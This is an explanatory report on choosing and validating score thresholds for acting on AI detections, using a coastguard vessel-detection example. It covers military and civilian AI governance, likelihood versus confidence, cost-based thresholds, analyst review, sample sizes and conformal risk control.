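A minimum score for treating a model's label as evidence seems easier to defend than a score that permits an attack. A force could rule that a label does not count as evidence if it scores below, say, 90% (an invented figure) or comes from conditions in which the model has not been tested, and still require human judgement for labels above the minimum. This would filter out weak detections without implying that a score of 91% makes an attack lawful. The rule would need an exception for warnings that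 a target may be civilian, because a 30% chance that a building is a school should stay on the record and worry a commander.

### The Pentagon's autonomy directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs weapons that can select or engage targets with some autonomy. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Those who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

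The directive grades systems by consequence, as the coastguard's table grades uses. Most autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review. Some supervised defences against incoming attacks are also exempt, provided they engage equipment and not people.

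Approval of an autonomous weapon is tied to its conditions of use. A new version with substantially different algorithms, target sets or operating environments may need a new review. For example, moving a target-recognition system from desert to snow could require one. The Department of Defense also requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing, and the armed services to train operators in the weapons' limitations under realistic conditions.

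The directive contains no accuracy figure, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The department thus expects to set limits for a system's performance while leaving each use of force to human judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that even the phrase about human judgement has lacked a clear definition.

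The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Software that only marks objects in satellite images for an analyst therefore appears to fall outside it, even if the analyst's report later leads to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. The argument is strongest where people have little time to question what the software recommends. But this change would bring a very wide range of software under the directive, including some that only sorts images.

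The 2023 directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to have been published, and Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive on 16 September.

### Civilian rules in the United States and Europe

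The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the use, the law and the organisation's own priorities.

The framework does call on organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance, record how far a system's test results apply beyond the test conditions, and make senior leaders responsible for decisions about risk. A coastguard could comply with a threshold of 60% or 95%, but not easily if no one had set a threshold and each duty officer used their own.

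The European Union's AI Act places most of its legal duties on the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it. Article 15 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also list any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. For an imagery model, these would probably include viewing angle, snow and rough seas.

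The Act leaves less to the user than NIST does, though it doesn't set a minimum percentage. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks and judge the remaining ones acceptable before selling the system. That judgement has to cover many customers, so a coastguard still needs its own threshold for its boats.

Software that finds vessels in a marine reserve probably doesn't count as high-risk under the Act, because the law enforcement and border control uses it lists mainly concern judgements about people. The coastguard can still copy the Act's requirement into its contract, so that the supplier must declare precision, recall and the conditions that reduce them.

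The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a company. A supplier that sells one model to both a navy and a fisheries agency can't rely on the exclusion for the civilian sale.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

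### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

The decision authority also has to understand what the analyst is reporting. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for written analysis. It assigns a percentage range to each expression of likelihood:

| Term | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5% to 20% |
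| Unlikely | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45% to 55% |
| Likely | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to 99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Analysts usually grade it as low, moderate or high. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. To prevent confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

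A calibrated probability belongs on the likelihood scale. The coastguard's near-vertical detection, at 93%, is "very likely" to be a vessel, and the oblique one, at 70%, is "likely" to be. Confidence depends on how much testing supports the figure and how closely the test conditions match those of the image.

The middle band, from 25 to 40 degrees, shows why an officer needs both a likelihood and a confidence level. At 90%, a detection in this band is "very likely" correct, but the 95% interval runs from 77% ("likely") to 96% ("almost certain"). The analyst might write: "The object is very likely a vessel. Confidence in this judgement is low because the developer tested few images at this angle." For an untested band, the card gives no basis for stating a likelihood, and the analyst should not infer one from the score.

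This confusion is easy to make because many developers call a model's raw score its "confidence". An officer who sees "confidence: 0.9" on a screen may report it as "high confidence", although the number is neither a calibrated likelihood nor a rating of the evidence's quality. The supplier could relabel the field "score" with almost no effort.

### Who answers for the decision

According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 keeps commanders at every level personally accountable. Naming an accountable person is necessary but may not give that person real control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Military Times reported. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the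 system's recommendation. People can hardly catch a model's errors without time or information, and experiments can test whether they catch them when they do have time.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that policymakers should ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions. Arms Control Today reported that a Senate panel approved a bill that would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic used to select targets. These records would help investigators tell whether an error came from a bad model, a bad threshold or a careless approval.

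Pentagon teams vary in how they manage AI risk. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their project requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. Still, if nobody monitors a system in use, a commander may be accepting an error rate that is no longer accurate.

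The coastguard can divide accountability among the same three jobs. The developer is accountable for the counts on the model card, the head of operations for the estimate of consequences and for approving the threshold, and the duty officer for applying it. For each decision, the log should record the model version, the image conditions, the calibrated probability, any analyst's finding and the name of the person who approved the action.

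Suppose the coastguard has approved patrols at 70%, and the duty officer sends the boat to an oblique detection that turns out to be a rock. If the log shows that the officer followed the rule, the wasted trip is one of the three in ten that the agency agreed to accept, and it would be unfair to blame the officer for it. But if the image came from an untested band and the officer skipped the analyst's check, the officer took a risk that only someone more senior was entitled to accept, even if the object turns out to be a vessel.

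## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

A coastguard that approves patrols at 70% should be able to explain why it did not choose 60% or 90%. It can work out a threshold from the costs of its two possible mistakes. In the patrol-boat example, a needless patrol counts as 60 units and a missed vessel as 40.

### The basic rule

Let p be the calibrated probability that a detection is a vessel. If the duty officer sends the boat, the trip is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is 60 × (1 − p). If the officer leaves the detection alone, the expected loss is 40 × p. The two are equal when p is 0.6, and above that sending the boat loses less. In general:

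action threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard account of this rule. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so costs of 600 and 400 would also give 0.6.

The best choice can go against the more likely answer. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Similarly, when a detection has a 55% chance of being a vessel, sending the boat has an expected loss of 27 units and not sending it has an expected loss of 22, so it is better not to send it.

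The formula sets the cost of correct decisions at zero, even though a patrol burns the same fuel whether or not it finds a vessel. It still works if the cost of a missed vessel is net of the patrol cost saved. Suppose a patrol costs 60 units and would prevent all of the 100 units of damage an undisturbed poacher does. Failing to send the boat to a real vessel then loses 100 units of fish but saves 60 units of patrol, a net loss of 40, which is the figure used in the example. A coastguard that entered the full 100 would get a threshold of 60 ÷ 160, or about 0.38, and would launch too often.

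Elkan warns about this kind of mistake, measuring different costs from different starting points. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that correct decisions can still be assigned a cost of zero, because the choice depends only on how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for each kind of object. But the coastguard can't add up these losses to predict its annual fuel bill, because they leave out the fuel for successful trips.

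The rule also assumes that every needless patrol costs the same. If a distant detection would take 80 units of patrol to reach, the net cost of a miss falls to 20 and the threshold rises to 0.8. If the trip would cost more than 100 units, the coastguard should not send the boat even if it is certain a vessel is there.

### Adding an analyst's check

The officer can also ask an analyst to look. The classic treatment of this third option is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class form of the rule, in which a mistake has a loss of 1 and declining to answer has a loss of c. The software should output "yes" when the probability is above 1 − c, "no" when it is below c, and no answer in between. If c is 0.2, it outputs an answer only when the probability is above 80%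 or below 20%.

The coastguard's two mistakes have different costs, so its limits are not symmetrical. Suppose a check costs 5 units and is always right. The officer compares it with each alternative:

- Sending the boat costs less than checking when 60 × (1 − p) is less than 5, which means p is above about 0.917 (1 − 5/60).
- Leaving the detection costs less than checking when 40 × p is less than 5, which means p is below 0.125 (5/40).

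Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, prove the same result for medical diagnosis. In their example, a review costs 1, a false alarm 5 and a missed illness 20. The software clears a patient only if the probability of illness is below 5%, and diagnoses illness at 80% or above.

For detections with a score of 0.9, the expected losses in each band of the coastguard's model card are:

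| Off-nadir angle and sea | Probability | Send the boat | Check | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25°, calm | 93% | 4.2 | 5 | 37.2 | Send |
| 25° to 40°, calm | 90% | 6.0 | 5 | 36.0 | Check |
| Over 40°, calm | 70% | 18.0 | 5 | 28.0 | Check |
| Up to 25°, rough | 80% | 12.0 | 5 | 32.0 | Check |

The same score leads to a patrol when the view is near-vertical and to a check when it is more than 40 degrees from vertical. Without an analyst, the officer would send the boat in all four cases, since every probability is above 0.6.

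The threshold falls inside the 95% interval for the near-vertical case, which runs from 90% to 95%. This matters little because the two choices have almost the same expected loss near a threshold. If the true probability is 90%, sending the boat without a check wastes one unit.

Once a check costs 24 units, the two limits meet at 0.6 and checking is not worthwhile at any probability. The range in which a check is worthwhile also narrows if the analyst sometimes makes mistakes. Physicians face the same choice when they decide whether to withhold treatment, test, or treat without a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for that choice, taking into account the test's reliability and risks.

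### One probability threshold, several score cut-offs

A needless patrol burns the same amount of fuel regardless of the satellite's viewing angle, so the action threshold should be a 91.7% probability in every angle band. But the score that corresponds to that probability differs between bands, so the cut-off score on the officer's screen has to differ too.

The coastguard finds it by inverting its calibration formula. Suppose the formula is Platt scaling, with a = 0.95 in every band and a separate b for each band, which is −1.24 for images above 40 degrees.

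1. Convert the threshold to log-odds: ln(0.917 ÷ 0.083) = 2.40.
2. Subtract b and divide by a: (2.40 + 1.24) ÷ 0.95 = 3.83.
3. Convert back to a score: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3.83)) = 0.98.

The same steps with 12.5% give the score below which the officer can leave a detection alone.

| Off-nadir angle and sea | b | Leave below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25°, calm | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 25° to 40°, calm | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
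| Over 40°, calm | −1.24 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Up to 25°, rough | −0.70 | 0.21 | 0.96 |

If the officer used the near-vertical cut-off of 0.88 everywhere, the boat would go out to oblique detections with only a 66% chance of being vessels.

Some of these cut-offs fall outside the range of scores the coastguard has tested. Its labelled detections scored between 0.3 and 0.95, so the 0.98 cut-off for oblique images assumes that the formula still holds above 0.95. Until the coastguard has results for higher scores, it should send all oblique detections to an analyst, whatever their score.

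A coastguard can also set a threshold by trying each possible score on the labelled detections from one band and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng point out that the scores need not be accurate probabilities for this to work, as long as higher-scoring detections are more likely to be vessels. But the resulting threshold fits only one set of costs and one base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that with calibrated scores, the user knows how to move the threshold when either changes.

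*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured how much calibration matters for software that either acts on a text or passes it to a human reviewer. A wrong action counted as much as ten reviews, so the formula gave a threshold of 0.9. With that threshold, one well-calibrated model had an average loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted on labelled examples. A poorly calibrated model had a loss of 0.99, hardly less than having a person review everything, and temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.79.

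When a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews, fitting a threshold by trial could do worse than using the formula. For one model, the fitted threshold cost 0.90 per item on new data, against 0.59 for the formula, because there were so few errors to fit it on. Temperature scaling may not help at such high thresholds either. With another model it raised the cost from 0.83 to 1.01 per item, although the difference came from five errors instead of one among 1,000 items. A coastguard that wants to act only at 99% confidence needs many labelled detections with very high scores, because most test sets contain few mistakes in that range.

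*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities are inaccurate. On overhead images that combined data from several remote-sensing instruments, separate thresholds for each class did better than Chow's rule. A coastguard could set different thresholds for detections labelled "vessel" and "platform" if the model is overconfident about only one of them.

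### When people dispute the costs

The arithmetic is easy once someone has supplied the 60 and the 40, but people who know the work well may disagree about both. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) describes the costs of wrong labels in combat identification as potentially high but "difficult to quantify".

Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999) considers a system that decides whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile from four sources, such as a radio challenge and a visual sighting. The sources can produce 54 combinations of results, and a rule must state for each one whether to declare the aircraft hostile, which allows about 10 million billion rules. Ralston ranked the combinations by how much more often hostile aircraft produce them than friendly aircraft do. Only 55 rules are then worth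 considering, each of which declares the aircraft hostile for every combination from the top of the list down to some cutoff. This separates the disputed part of the problem, choosing the cutoff, from the rest.

Those 55 rules depend only on test data. Choosing among them requires the base rate and the costs of error, and Ralston describes the costs as subjective judgements by command authorities. He also included labels such as "unknown, assume enemy", which do less harm when wrong because they need not lead to an attack. His sensor figures and costs were illustrative, so the study demonstrates a method and does not recommend a threshold.

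The coastguard can find out whether its dispute over the cost of a needless patrol matters by changing that cost and seeing which decisions change. Suppose the head of operations thinks it should be 120, because fruitless trips also make crews distrust the system, while a colleague thinks 30 is enough. The other costs stay the same.

| | False alarm costs 30 | Costs 60 | Costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
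| Act above | 83% | 92% | 96% |
| Up to 25°, calm (93%) | Send | Send | Check |
| 25° to 40°, calm (90%) | Send | Check | Check |
| Up to 25°, rough (80%) | Check | Check | Check |
| Over 40°, calm (70%) | Check | Check | Check |

Doubling the cost of a needless patrol from 60 to 120 units changes only the near-vertical decision. Oblique detections go to an analyst under all three estimates, so the two officials can write that part of the rule without settling their disagreement. For the near-vertical band, sending a patrol and checking first have the same expected cost when a needless patrol costs about 71 units (5 ÷ 0.07). The officials therefore only need to decide whether a needless patrol costs more than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

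The table covers costs that arise only when a trip is fruitless. Higher fuel prices would make successful trips more expensive too, which would lower the net cost of a miss.

It is best to choose the range of costs before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the value that favours a preferred decision. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of software that helps allocate donated kidneys, fixed seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91% down to 10%. If a decision stays the same across that range, the exact costs hardly matter.

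### A limit instead of a price

Some harms have no agreed value. For example, a commander may refuse to say how many units of fuel equal an injury. The alternative is to set a limit on one kind of error and accept however many errors of the other kind result.

*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) sets thresholds for detectors in self-driving cars from a user's requirement, because the costs of missed and false detections vary with the use and are hard to define. The user can require the software to keep 95% of the correct detections and remove as many false ones as it can, or to remove 95% of the false detections and accept the loss of correct ones. Either way, recall can only stay the same or fall.

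The table uses the coastguard's 1,600 labelled detections, 987 of which are real vessels, to show the downside of such a limit. For simplicity, it ignores the differences between condition bands.

| Lowest score acted on | Patrols | Needless | Share needless | Vessels left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 640 | 105 | 16.4% | 452 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 183 | 20.3% | 270 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 333 | 27.8% | 120 |
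| 0.3 | 1,600 | 613 | 38.3% | 0 |

If at most a quarter of patrols may be needless, the lowest cut-off in the table that qualifies is 0.7, and the coastguard leaves 270 vessels alone. If the limit is a fifth, the cut-off rises to 0.85 and the coastguard leaves 452 vessels alone.

A limit still implies a judgement about how bad a needless patrol is relative to a missed vessel, even though nobody has to state it. The tighter limit avoids 78 needless patrols but misses 182 more vessels. This is worthwhile only if a needless patrol is at least 2.3 times as bad as a missed vessel, and the coastguard's own costs put it at 1.5 times. Whoever approves a limit should see the last column of the table as well as the percentage.

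They should also ask what the percentage is a share of. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, sets limits of 5% and 1% on the false-positive rate, the share of genuine items the software wrongly flags. It then picks the threshold that catches the most AI-written text within each limit. In a remote reserve where 980 of 1,000 candidates are not vessels, a 5% limit of this kind would permit 49 false alarms, with only 20 vessels to find. A coastguard that wants at most 5% of its patrols to be needless has to set the limit as a share of patrols.

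When software can also refer a case to an analyst, the rule must limit referrals, because otherwise the software could meet any error limit by referring everything. *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (Laine, 2005), a US Air Force dissertation, therefore set acceptable error rates and a maximum share of cases the software could decline to classify, then looked for the thresholds that found the most targets within those limits. Achievable performance was sensitive to both limits and to the base rate.

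### Costs that fall on other people

An agency that estimates costs from its own budget will leave out the costs to everyone else. When a coastguard misses a poacher, islanders who live off the fish lose more than the coastguard does. If counting their loss raises the cost of a miss from 40 to 90, the probability above which the officer should act on a detection falls from 12.5% to about 6%.

False alarms can also harm people outside the organisation using the model. Suppose the coastguard uses it to pick out fishing vessels, and each mistaken stop costs another boat's crew 40 units in lost time. Including this loss brings the full cost of a false alarm to 100 units and raises the action threshold from 92% to 95%, so even the near-vertical detection at 93% needs a check before the coastguard acts.

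*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) examines a similar problem in courts, which need rules for detaining defendants who might commit a violent crime before trial. A single risk threshold for everyone does the most for public safety, and raising it reduces the number of people whom courts detain wrongly. A low threshold mostly benefits people other than those it puts in jail, so averaging its effects over everyone can hide who is harmed.

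According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a single threshold is best for everyone only if the costs and benefits are the same for everyone. A mistaken stop may delay a company's trawler by an hour but leave a subsistence fisher without food for the day. The coastguard could use a higher threshold where small boats work, although it often won't know whose boat it is looking at. In an attack, the people harmed by a mistake would include civilians, whom the law protects even when a commander's estimate of the costs would favour attacking.

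### When analysts are busy

The cost of 5 units per check applies when an analyst is free. If the queue is long, checking one detection delays another. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of consulting an expert depend on the current state of the system, because experts can handle only a limited number of cases.

Suppose twice as many detections need a check as the analysts can handle. Choosing among them at random would waste the analysts' time, since a check saves far more for some detections than for others. At 70%, a check saves 13 units compared with sending the boat at once, but at 90% it saves only 1. The coastguard can sort the queue by this saving, or raise the nominal cost of a check until the queue is short enough. Raising the cost to 10 units narrows the range for checking from 12.5–92% to 25–83%.

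A detection at 90% would therefore prompt a check on a quiet day and a patrol on a busy one. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is wasted fuel. It would be a poor rule for using force, because a backlog would lower the standard of evidence for an attack. The action threshold for force should stay fixed, and detections that nobody has had time to check should wait.

If the coastguard is short of boats, it may not be able to send a patrol to every detection that passes the threshold, whatever kind of threshold it uses. It then has to rank those detections. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) accounts for such limits when setting the threshold, by weighing missed high-risk cases against the number of interventions the threshold would trigger.

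### Small risks add up

A limit on the risk of error in each decision does not limit the total number of errors. If an organisation acts only when the chance of error is 2% or less, and acts 1,000 times, it can expect up to 20 errors. If the chance is exactly 2% each time and errors are independent, at least one error is more likely than not after 35 actions.

The expected number of needless actions is lower when most detections acted on are above the threshold. The coastguard's threshold of 91.7% allows for up to 10 needless trips in 120, but if the detections it acts on have an average 95% chance of being correct, it should expect 6. The actual number will vary from year to year, and will vary more when many detections come from the same few images.

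An analyst will catch none of these high-confidence errors, because the rule sends only doubtful detections for checking. Better calibration will not eliminate them either, because some confident predictions are wrong even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, as Cui and colleagues point out.

Under the cost rule, this total is acceptable. If a new satellite doubles the number of detections, the coastguard makes twice as many needless trips, but it also catches twice as many poachers, and each decision is still worthwhile. This reasoning holds only if the costs of separate errors add up. The tenth mistaken stop of boats from the same village may do much more damage than the first, because by then the fishers have stopped reporting poachers. In that case, the coastguard also needs a limit on the yearly total.

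To expect no more than 3 needless trips in 120, the coastguard would have to keep the average chance of error at or below 2.5%. It could do so by acting only on detections with at least a 97.5% chance of being correct and having analysts check the rest. It could also keep the old threshold and make fewer trips, but if its detections averaged a 95% chance of being correct, it would expect 3 errors after only 60 trips. A per-decision threshold should therefore come with an estimate of how many decisions it will govern, and the coastguard should revisit the threshold when that number grows.

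## Checking that errors stay below the limit

If a coastguard acts only on detections rated at least 99% likely to be correct, no more than 1% of the detections it acts on should be wrong. The actual error rate may be higher if the calibration is poor or out of date. To check, the coastguard takes detections that passed the threshold but were not used for calibration, establishes what each object really was, and counts the errors.

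### How many detections a test needs

Suppose 100 accepted detections all turn out to be correct. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would manage this in 37% of such tests, and one that is wrong 2% of the time would manage it in 13%. The result therefore does little to support a 1% limit. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a model exactly at the limit would get through it without an error no more than 5% of the time:

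(1 − limit)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299 for a limit of 1% and 59 for a limit of 5%. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same numbers.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good models. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 detections, a tenth of the limit, would fail 26% of tests with 299 detections. The coastguard can allow a few errors if it fixes the number before the test and checks more detections.

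| Errors allowed | Detections needed, 5% limit | Detections needed, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

With three errors allowed in 773 detections, the same good model would pass 99% of the time.

The people who label the test detections must make far fewer mistakes than the limit allows. If they mislabel 1% of the objects, even a perfect model will seem to make at least one error in 95% of tests with 299 detections.

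The limit for a patrol boat can be looser than 1%. Suppose the head of operations decides to allow errors in no more than 10% of near-vertical detections scoring about 0.9. The model card shows 21 errors in 300, which is just few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is within that limit.

### Condition bands and repeated images

Three ranges of viewing angle, two sea states and two seasons make 12 condition bands. Testing a 1% limit takes 299 detections without an error in each band, or 3,588 in all. Running 12 tests also makes it more likely that a model passes one by luck. A model exactly at the limit in every band would have a 46% chance of passing in at least one. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 546 error-free detections per band, or 6,552 in all.

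These numbers assume that the detections are independent, but detections from one satellite pass share the same conditions and tend to be right or wrong together. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), a study of software for finding dark vessels, therefore recommends testing on regions or periods that the developer kept out of training. A single rock can also cause a false alarm on every pass, so 20 false alarms may give a coastguard evidence about only one object.

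If each image contains ten detections and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the coastguard needs about 840 detections from 84 images to learn as much as it would from 299 independent ones. Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) allowed for such correlation in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*. They cut each of 403 radar scenes into four tiles for processing, but counted the scenes as samples rather than the 1,612 tiles.

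### Selective classification with guaranteed risk

The tests above check a cut-off that someone has already chosen. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method for choosing the cut-off from labelled data. The method needs a trained model, a set of labelled examples with scores, an error limit and a confidence level. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but predictions with higher scores should be more reliable.

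1. Sort the examples by score and try the middle score as a cut-off.
2. Count the errors among the examples that pass, and use the binomial formula behind the table above to find the highest error rate consistent with that count.
3. If this rate is below the limit, try a lower cut-off, which accepts more examples. If not, try a higher one.
4. Keep halving the range until the search ends.

Trying several cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the method requires more confidence at each step. A search through 1,000 examples takes ten steps, and the allowed chance of wrongly passing a cut-off at each step is a tenth of what it would be for a single test. At a 1% limit, a cut-off with no errors then needs 528 accepted examples instead of 299. The coastguard's 21 errors in 300 would no longer support its 10% limit if the coastguard had found the cut-off by searching those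 same 300 detections.

The method promises that, with the chosen confidence, the error rate among accepted detections is below the limit. The price is the share of detections it sets aside. Geifman and El-Yaniv asked for 99.9% confidence on three collections of ordinary photographs, with these results:

| Photographs | Accepted at a 2% limit | Accepted at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 85% | 96% |
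| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 21% | 45% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 26% | 49% |

The network for CIFAR-10 misclassified about 6.5% of images before any filtering, so a 2% limit was fairly easy to meet. On the harder datasets, the same limit left about three-quarters of the images for someone else to classify. A coastguard with similar results would need enough analysts to check those images.

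This guarantee fits the coastguard's claim about accepted detections, but it has no bearing on vessels that the model never reported.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, can limit misses. It takes labelled examples, a score for each and an error limit.

Suppose the coastguard wants to miss no more than 5% of vessels. It gathers 199 vessels that it knows were present, gives a score of 0 to any that the model failed to report, and ranks all the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at this position in the ranking, rounded down:

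limit × (number of vessels + 1)

The cut-off is the tenth-lowest score, because 0.05 × 200 = 10. If the next vessel is like the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the cut-off.

In technical terms, "like the others" means that the old and new examples are exchangeable. If someone shuffled them together, nothing about them would show which came last.

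The 5% is an average over all the sets of vessels the coastguard might have collected. With only 19 vessels, the rule sets the cut-off at the lowest score. This keeps the average miss rate within 5%, but in 38% of such sets the true miss rate would be above 5%. To be 95% confident that a cut-off at the lowest score keeps the true miss rate within 5%, the coastguard would need 59 vessels, as in the zero-error test.

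In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) applied the rule to two small detectors that look for fire and smoke in camera images. He set the cut-off on half of 4,306 test images, measured the results on the other half and repeated this 200 times. Average miss rates met limits of 10%, 5% and 1%. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% increased false alarms from 1.2%–3.0% of harmless images to 6.7%–21.9%.

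The trade-off worsened so steeply because the detectors had drawn no box around some fires and plumes, even with the score threshold set at 0.001. Changing the threshold can't recover an object that has no box. If a coastguard's model fails to report 3% of vessels at any score, adjusting the threshold can't bring its miss rate down to 1%.

Conformal prediction can also replace a single label with a set, such as "vessel or plane", that contains the true label with a stated probability. A coastguard might decide to act only when the set contains just "vessel". But the stated probability applies across all sets, not to the single-label sets alone. If it is 90%, and 900 of 1,000 sets contain the true label, all 100 errors could still be among the 400 sets that have a single label.

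### Conformal risk control

A large image may contain many vessels, and the coastguard may care about the share it misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal method to losses of this kind. The user supplies labelled images, a limit and a loss for each image, such as the share of its vessels that the model misses. The method then takes the highest cut-off that satisfies this condition:

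(sum of losses over n images + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 treats the next image as if the model will miss everything in it. This has the largest effect when there are few labelled images. For a 10% limit, Nisfer and colleagues calculate that the average loss on the labelled images can be at most 8.2% with 50 images, 5.5% with 20 and 1.0% with 10, and that no cut-off qualifies with fewer than nine.

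The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next image is within the limit. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on medical images of polyps with a 10% limit, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the miss rate exceeded 10% in more than four splits out of ten. An agency that needs every batch of images to stay below 10% should therefore set the method's limit lower than that.

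The original method requires a loss that never rises when the cut-off falls. Misses meet this requirement, but the share of accepted detections that are wrong does not, because it can rise or fall. For example, if the only detection above 0.9 is a rock, the share is 100%, and lowering the cut-off to 0.8 reduces it to 10% if that adds nine vessels. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the original method can fail by almost any amount for losses that can move both ways. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for such losses, provided the procedure for choosing the cut-off is stable.

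*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to object detectors. They choose the score cut-off first, so that objects the model overlooks count against the limit, and then add a margin and a set of possible labels to each box. In one of their results, listed in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the measured loss for missing boxes on 2,500 everyday photographs was 1.9%, against a limit of 2%, and the detector kept an average of 11.7 boxes per photograph.

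In *The Uncertain Object*, Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) used conformal methods to limit the percentage of objects that a detector misses in aerial and satellite surveillance images. They found the approach simple and effective.

Nisfer and colleagues had much less success with flood maps from Sentinel-1 radar images. They set a 10% limit on the share of water pixels missed. In each of ten tests, they trained and calibrated the model on a set of floods and then applied it to one they had left out. In eight tests, the method set the cut-off to zero, which marks every usable pixel as flooded. These maps missed no water, but they covered between 4 and 22 times the true area of water. In the other two tests, the miss rates were 17% in Somalia and 20% in Nigeria, although Nigeria had only four images.

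The model's map of the Mekong flood had an overlap of 0.86 with the true map at an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, but only 0.24 at the cut-off that met the limit. A supplier that advertises a guaranteed miss rate should therefore also state how many false alarms come with it.

### Why an average can hide a bad band

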